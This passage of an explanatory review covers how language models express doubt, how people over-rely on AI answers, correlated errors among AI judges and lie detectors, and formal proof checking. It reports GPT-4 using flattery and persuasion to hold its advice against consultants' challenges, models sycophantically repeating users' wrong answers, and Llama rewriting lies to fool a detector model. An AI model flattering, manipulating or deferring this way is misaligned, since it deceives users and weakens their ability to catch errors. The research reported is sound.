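| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not stated | +21.1 points |
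| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |

Inserting a confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation made Gemma much less likely to leave a question open. Of the 383 questions on which it had abstained without the inserted answer, it repeated the wrong answer on 160 and still abstained on 190. The insistent user made gpt-oss and Qwen more likely to leave a question open. They may have been resisting pressure, or they may have been responding to the user's request for confirmation. A model that replied that it couldn't confirm the answer counted as abstaining, even if it would have replied the same way to a polite request. Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Testing a user who was just as certain but didn't ask for confirmation would provide the missing comparison.

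The insistent user also lowered the models' accuracy when the passages contained the right answer. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 95 to 82 per cent, and it abstained more often than it agreed with the user. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73 to 40 per cent. It almost never abstained, and it repeated the user's wrong answer 49 per cent of the time.

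## How does expressed confidence affect people's trust?

A model that isn't sure of an answer can answer and express doubt instead of abstaining, for example by writing "It was probably 1912" or "I'm 70 per cent sure it was 1912". This helps people only if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right and they respond sensibly, for instance by checking the doubtful answers.

### Words and numbers for doubt

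People use words like "possible" loosely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people and language models express doubt. In the studies it cites, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. People also took the word to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, though the two were equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to allow for this.

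Words that weaken a statement, which linguists call hedges, don't always express doubt. Someone who tells their manager "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be quite sure the manager misunderstood it. People round numbers, so "a 65 per cent chance" may mean roughly two in three, even though numbers look more exact than words. Listeners tend to prefer numbers. Speakers tend to prefer words, although in medicine they often prefer numbers too.

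Models hedge less predictably. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short excerpts. It was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged in 7.5 per cent of its replies and never declined to answer. In their own tests of five commercial models, they found calibration errors of up to 44 per cent. The results ranged from a perfect match, with strong wording for right answers and weak wording for wrong ones, to strong wording being more common when the answer was wrong.

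Researchers calculate such errors for words by turning the words into numbers, using their own judgement or surveys of how people understand them. Suppose a survey puts "probably" at 70 per cent, and a model writes "probably" for answers that are right 90 per cent of the time. The model counts as 20 points off, although a regular user could learn how reliable its "probably" answers are. Researchers who use this method assume that a model's "probably" should mean what the average person's does.

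Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt, an approach they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. Models would have to do this selectively, because people also hedge to be polite. If a model softened every correction to avoid offending its user, the user could no longer tell from its hedges which answers were doubtful.

Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. In a famous experiment, people read a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. They thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 political judgements that people had already made in an earlier study. People sometimes rated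 a combination as more probable than either of its parts. GPT-5 sometimes rated it as more probable than one part but never more probable than both, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100 per cent. This makes GPT-5 more consistent than people, but not necessarily better calibrated. For example, someone who gives rain in London in December a 10 per cent chance and no rain a 90 per cent chance is consistent, but their estimate for rain is much too low.

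### What readers infer from an answer

Most users never see the probability that a model assigns to its answer, and have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much they miss. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

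| Model | Probability inside the model | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia questions | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People were also badly calibrated. Their confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too confident. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

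The researchers' choice of questions probably exaggerates this overconfidence. They wanted roughly equal numbers at each level of the model's confidence, so they included far more low-confidence questions than a typical user would meet, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent right. Even a participant who knew GPT-3.5's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

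In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, from bare statements of about nine words to long explanations, which typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer received more confidence than a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements.

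Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may be partly responsible. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may produce text that is more convincing than the answer warrants. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. The study doesn't test either explanation.

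Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers estimated this by keeping only the cases from the second experiment in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. People who read matched wording were better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate. Knowing that one option is doubtful does not show which of the others is right. Overall, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model's answers to the same questions.

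### From "maybe" to "I am certain"

Small differences in wording can have large effects. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each of several dozen phrases. These are some of the results:

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
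| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, too few for the differences between neighbouring rows to mean much.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether such phrases work the same way outside English. They had three models answer about 7,500 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with instructions to include an expression of confidence. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", it was wrong 15 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. That difference is partly because GPT-4o answered fewer questions correctly in Mandarin overall. With the smallest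 model, Llama 3.1 8B, 49 per cent of strongly worded answers were wrong.

GPT-4o's expressions of confidence broadly matched how speakers of each language talk. In Japanese, where speakers hedge a great deal, 59 per cent of its expressions were weak, while in Mandarin 80 per cent were strong. Rathi and colleagues also gave bilingual people hard geography questions, showed them only the beginning of each answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation, perhaps because they were used to hearing hedges in Japanese from people who weren't in doubt. This largely cancelled out any caution that the weaker wording might have encouraged.

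People rely on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, even more than on answers that express strong confidence. This matters because models seldom express confidence or doubt unless told to. The finding fits Levine's truth-default theory, since a plain answer gives people no reason to be suspicious.

Participants in these tasks had little information besides the phrase, so it probably influenced them more than it would in a full answer. They also never learned what the answer was, so the results measure only how willing they were to rely on it, not whether doubt makes people more accurate.

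### "I'm not sure, but..."

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to save time. Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, includes rejecting correct answers. An experiment on expressed doubt therefore has to measure what people say about the system, how often they accept its correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones.

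Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an early experiment of this kind. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw them without hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

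The researchers compared the two forms because marketing research had found that first-person hedges persuade people more, just as "probably" persuades more than "possibly". They wanted to know whether the first person would also be better at putting people off. These are the results, with the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Believed the AI was trustworthy | Wanted to use the AI |
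|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked | Not asked |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

The averages imply that people's agreement with the AI's wrong answers fell from about 67 to 52 per cent, while their agreement with its right answers stayed at 95 per cent or more. These figures are approximate because the published averages are statistical estimates, but Kim and colleagues also conclude that accuracy rose because of less overreliance. Disagreeing more often at random would not have raised accuracy, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and people would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones.

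It is less obvious how the hedges did this, because the researchers had added them at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have made people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. Their accuracy was similar with a hedge (76 per cent) and without one (74 per cent), so occasional hedges may have made them more careful throughout.

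This would also explain why better-matched wording didn't improve people's answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so they had no way to act on their doubts. The number of options may matter too, since anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one.

Expressed doubt can therefore improve people's final accuracy, at least when they can check the answer elsewhere. But in this experiment it only brought accuracy back to about the level of people without AI, nearly all of whom searched for themselves. The benefit might also be smaller with a better system. If a system is right nine times out of ten, rejecting its answers at random loses nine right answers for every wrong one avoided. Hedges would then help only if they appeared mainly on wrong answers or led people to check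 answers rather than just reject them. Microsoft gives "I'm not sure, but it seems..." as an example of good design, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

People's stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. First-person hedges made people want to use the system less but hardly changed how trustworthy they believed it to be. People's reports of checking sources were also unreliable. Depending on the group, they reported using the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of the answers but clicked on a link for only 31 to 35 per cent, though some may have counted reading the links' titles as using the sources.

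### Explanations and sources

If doubt works by making people check, it matters what they can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a small study in which people answered questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud. In one task, someone puts a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after it. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size and so got the total for the last square wrong. A participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it.

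Overall, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these cases they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. The researchers asked participants not to search for answers themselves. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised agreement from 67 to 78 per cent, which also made people more accurate. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Is That Clear?* that explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice in earlier research, and that sources helped people reject wrong answers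 in the Theta experiment.

An explanation can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. In one explanation, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a contradiction was good evidence of an error, but most wrong explanations didn't contain one. In the earlier study, people who noticed a contradiction often asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. When ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, one participant checked individual facts with it over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

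### Confidence labels

Some designers prefer to show doubt in a label next to the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such labels, which they call factuality indicators, on 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and most people also saw a label, such as "high confidence", "30%" or a row of source icons.

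People rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer gave a starting drug dose that was five times too high. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Stated confidence and correctness had about the same small effect on ratings.

The type of label made even less difference. Ratings in the groups with labels often did not differ from those in the group without them. These comparisons may hide some of the effect, because each type of label showed high confidence to some people and low confidence to others, and averaging partly cancels out their opposing effects.

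The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked people again how much they trusted the chatbot. The type of label no longer affected trust, but correctness had a very large effect. Labels can still be useful, since people need them most before they know whether an answer is right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.5 points on average if the answer proved right and fell by 1.4 if it proved wrong. It also fell further, on average, after high confidence than after low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error more harshly, but the larger fall may also reflect the higher starting point, since high confidence had raised trust beforehand.

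The experiment measured only opinions. Nobody had to decide whether to rely on an answer, so it can't show whether labels reduce overreliance.

Interviews with eight users suggest why labels may have had so little effect. Some took a confidence score to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Most of the eight preferred percentages to words, but percentages don't help much if people disagree about what they measure.

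### Reactions to "I am unable to answer"

People like doubt even less when it leaves them without an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the group, the AI abstained on none, two or four questions. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false. Some groups also saw a reason for each abstention, either that the AI hadn't found enough information or that the information conflicted.

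On average, people were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with abstentions. An abstention without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when the AI abstained twice. When it abstained four times, a reason raised the score only to 1.4, and that rise could be due to chance.

Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred false answers to abstentions, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. But both findings are averages. People probably believed many of the false answers, and it makes sense to be satisfied with an answer you believe. To show that people knowingly prefer a falsehood to an abstention, researchers would have to look only at the answers each person recognised as false.

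Abstaining also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate. In principle it should, because a system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong will be right more often when it does answer. But in this experiment, half of the answers were false no matter how often the AI abstained, so people were right not to see them as more accurate. A fairer test would have the AI abstain mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

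If developers use similar ratings in preference training, a model could learn that a plausible falsehood pleases people more than "I am unable to answer". Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage models to guess by giving no credit for abstaining, and ratings like these would do the same. The effect might be stronger with users who dislike uncertainty. People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring this dislike gave systems that abstained a lower overall rating and distinguished less well between true and false answers.

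### When the model asks first

A model can ask for missing information instead of guessing or abstaining. Zheng and colleagues tested how such clarifying questions affect how people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

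| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept any response, but hardly changed how well they told correct responses from faulty ones. In signal detection terms, d′ was 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them, while the criterion moved from 0 to −0.38. People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly from the other group's, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown the change in reliance.

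Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses better suited the people who had been asked about their preferences. The assistant followed their answers, whereas the researchers' program chose a preference at random for the other group. But a two-week wait still misses a one-week deadline, even if the response matches how someone prefers to install the lock.

People were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of a response that the questions had covered. They accepted 60 per cent of responses with an error in those parts and 43 per cent of responses with an error elsewhere. Preferences may explain some of this gap too, because the other parts didn't always suit people, which gave them another reason to ask for changes. But preferences can't easily explain why people who asked for changes also identified the error less often when it was in a part the questions had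 covered. People described the error correctly for 23 per cent of responses with an error in those parts and 37 per cent of the rest.

At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 per cent of the time when they said they had noticed the error, 90 per cent when they said they had only suspected a problem, and 92 per cent when they said they had noticed nothing. Some may have remembered a suspicion only after hearing about the error. If the suspicions were real, they rarely led anyone to ask for a change.

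## Do these habits make errors easier or harder to catch?

An error that one person misses does less harm if a second checker finds it. Suppose two editors check a report that contains 100 errors, and each misses 30. If their misses are independent, the second editor misses 30 per cent of the 30 errors that the first let through, so 9 remain. If they miss the same errors, all 30 remain.

Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

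share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

| Each checker misses | Correlation between misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 14% |
| 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 55% | 0 | 30% |

A shared truth bias can therefore let errors through in two ways. If both checkers accept the same plausible falsehoods, their misses become more correlated. The bias can also make each checker accept more claims, true or false. As the last row shows, two checkers who each miss 55 per cent of errors let 30 per cent through even when their misses are unrelated.

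### One model checking another

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge immediately, without reasoning, whether claims from five collections were true. On average, a pair of models both accepted 30.2 per cent of the false claims. The researchers then adjusted the models' thresholds so that each accepted only as many claims as a probe trained on its internal activity did, and the figure fell to 13.3 per cent. Because the models and claims were the same both times, the drop shows directly that a readiness to say "yes" accounted for more than half of the shared misses. However, a stricter threshold also makes a model reject more true claims.

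About 9 percentage points of the remaining 13.3 per cent would have occurred even if the models' misses had been independent, and only about 4 came from correlation.

Misses that come from saying "yes" too readily are also the easiest to expose. The researchers paired opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, so that exactly one claim in each pair was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be seen without an answer key. With the usual thresholds, 71 to 98 per cent of the misses shared by two models showed up in this way, depending on the collection. After the adjustment, 30 to 78 per cent did. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent and looks just like a correct answer.

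Choosing models from different families did little to prevent shared errors. When the researchers used one type of probe to read each model's verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims if they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent if they came from different families. With another type of probe, the rate was about half a percentage point higher for pairs from different families.

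Other studies find that models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors distort grading, because a model that marks another's work counts a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The study's judge models overrated models weaker than themselves.

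Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

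About half of the wrong answers on those 51 items were "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5 per cent of the items in the test, so these shared errors didn't come from presuming truth. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of AI judge made the same mistakes, and that both graded work more harshly than human raters did. Checkers that are too strict in the same places raise the same false alarms rather than missing the same errors. To find out whether a second model will help, a developer therefore has to measure whether the shared mistakes are mostly false alarms or mostly missed errors.

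### When the AI calls someone a liar

An AI can also check what people say, with a person making the final decision. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each judged ten statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half were lies. With each statement, participants saw a fictional AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), then gave their own on the same scale. The detector was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others.

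This table shows roughly where people ended up, calculated from the published average shifts and the range of verdicts in the design:

| | Detector's average verdict | People with the accurate detector | People with the poor detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector said "true" | +25 | +22 | +17 |
| Detector said "lie" | −25 | −8 | −3 |

People with the accurate detector almost fully accepted its verdict when it classified someone as honest, but moved only about a third of the way towards its verdict when it classified someone as lying. The word "reject" in the title is a little strong, since on average they still leaned slightly towards "lie". But their changes made the results worse. The detector alone rated an honest statement above a lie 90 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people who saw its verdicts.

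Loconte and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that people moved further from the detector's verdict the more confident it was. Some of this is arithmetic, because someone who ignored the detector and left the slider in the middle would be about 5 points from an unsure verdict and 45 from a very confident one. The difference between "lie" and "true" verdicts is better evidence, because the arithmetic is the same for both.

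The experiment shows that people discount accusations, but not why. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people's default belief in honesty is hard to dislodge, and that falsely accusing someone has bad social consequences. People who thought they were better than the detector also departed further from its verdicts. No group judged the statements without a detector, so the study can't separate the detector's influence from people's existing tendency to believe statements.

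Discounting accusations may also be sensible outside the laboratory. Suppose a detector is right about 89 per cent of honest statements and 89 per cent of lies, and one statement in ten is a lie. In 1,000 statements, it correctly flags 89 lies and wrongly flags 99 honest statements, so an accusation is more likely to be wrong than right. The instructions told participants that the statements included both truths and lies, but not that half were lies. If they assumed that most people are honest, their assumption was right in general but wrong for this experiment.

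People don't always resist accusations. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and others, in which some participants could choose whether to see an algorithm's verdict. Those who asked for it were more likely to accept an accusation than those who saw it automatically. Investigators usually choose to consult a lie detector, and may already be suspicious when they do.

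### Rewriting a lie

Automated lie detectors also have a weakness. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and the model Llama 3.3 to rewrite personal stories so that a detector would change its verdict, while keeping the original meaning. The detector, a smaller language model trained on such stories, had judged 78 per cent of them correctly. Participants and Llama worked on one story at a time, with up to ten tries, and saw the detector's verdict after each try.

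| | Lies that passed as true | True stories that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten tries | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten tries | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, first try only | 53.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, asked only to paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

The 90.6 per cent is the share of lies that eventually passed, so it overstates how often a single rewrite succeeds. In the last row, more than a third of the lies passed after one plain paraphrase, with no instruction to deceive. That result may matter more in practice, because someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up a false insurance claim might get it past a detector like this one without trying to.

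The researchers used only stories that the detector had originally judged correctly and with high confidence, so some of its verdicts would probably have weakened after any change to the stories. But they chose the true stories in the same way, and the detector judged hardly any of those to be lies after paraphrasing. The model's writing seems to make the detector more likely to judge a story true, whatever instructions the model is given.

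Pfründer and colleagues explain this with truth-default theory. A detector trained to recognise signs of lying classifies a story as true when it doesn't find any, and a thorough rewrite can remove many signs at once. This interpretation rests on one detector. People were able to change its verdicts in both directions, which suggests that they have some idea of what lies look like, although they do little better than chance at spotting them. The study didn't test whether the rewritten lies would also be more convincing to human readers.

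### Challenging the model

People who doubt an AI's answer often ask the AI about it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that when consultants in a Harvard study tried to expose a model's mistakes, it responded with flattery and other persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo of Harvard, Kate Kellogg of MIT and others. Consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies to 72 consultants who questioned the model's advice.

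When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its good relationship with the consultant. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested analysis.

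Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, but that may be the number in the wider experiment, not just those who challenged the model.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A student who defended a business plan against a professor's doubts wouldn't necessarily be doing anything wrong. If no brand was clearly the right choice, nobody can tell from the study how many errors the persuasion concealed. Asking a model to justify its answer also invites a justification. Randazzo says that users are persuaded or worn down, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. The study therefore documents how GPT-4 replied to challenges, but the effect of those replies on missed errors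 is mostly inferred.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models keep their answers when someone argues against them, and reports a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. Backing down too easily is no more helpful than refusing to back down, because a challenge helps the user catch errors only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. If a model defends nine out of ten of its right answers and nine out of ten of its wrong ones, the user can't tell from its defence whether a particular answer is right. The same is true if it backs down nine times out of ten in both cases.

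Models have also become better at persuading. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts could earn £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. This makes the unrequested analysis in the consultants' conversations look more worrying, but the experiments measured changes of opinion and donations to charity, not whether an AI can talk someone out of a correct objection.

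Walsh reports that the researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the first model's output. Both methods avoid the persuasion, but a judge that shares the first model's misconceptions will approve the same errors.

### Errors that nobody suspects

In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI and misinformation, opening with students who used references that an AI had invented. He argues that most information is accurate enough, and that fact-checking is the best way to find out when it isn't. But according to his theory, people seldom check a falsehood unless something makes them suspicious.

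A made-up reference has an author, a title and a year, so it looks like a real one. Looking it up would reveal the problem within a minute, but it goes unnoticed because people don't check. People who know a lot about AI can make the same mistake. Axios reports that *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

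Levine's essay doesn't test its argument with an experiment. Researchers could do so by giving people AI-written texts with the same false references, warning half the people that some references might be invented, and counting how many in each group looked any up. If Levine is right, the warning should increase checking far more than giving people an extra hour would. His argument also suggests that even imperfect automated fact-checkers could be useful. A program can check every reference in an essay, including those nobody doubts, and can look up whether a book exists however convincing its title sounds.

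### Checkers that presume nothing

A proof assistant such as Lean goes further, because it accepts no step without a proof. Human mathematicians can't work like this. A referee reading a long paper presumes that routine steps and earlier published results are correct, and concentrates on whatever looks doubtful.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much can depend on such presumptions. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The proof that the list of them is complete is about 15,000 pages long, and mathematicians have relied on it for decades. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, which dozens of AI agents directed by its staff wrote in 24 days. The work exposed errors,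 most of them minor, in the published arguments.

This somewhat supports both the mathematicians' habits and the checking. The mathematicians had presumed the proof was sound, and the theorem held up. But nobody could be sure the errors were small until someone had checked every step.

Because the checker is strict, it also matters much less who wrote the proof. Agents that share misconceptions or write very persuasively still can't get an invalid step accepted. But the same strictness makes Lean reject correct steps until someone supplies the details, as Fortnow found with his own paper.

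Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer trying to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that deletes every number and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a correct proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Similarly, if the formal definition of a simple group accidentally excluded some simple groups, a valid proof could lead us to accept an incomplete list as complete. A valid proof also doesn't establish its conclusion if it assumes a false hypothesis, which is the risk with the results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

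Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what the author intended, as Szeider did for OpenAI's refutation of that hypothesis. This reader can also be too trusting, and a model that helped write the statement may share the misunderstanding. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so the reader can realistically question every line. It also helps to try the statement on simple cases. For example, testing the sorting requirement on an empty output would have revealed the mistake.
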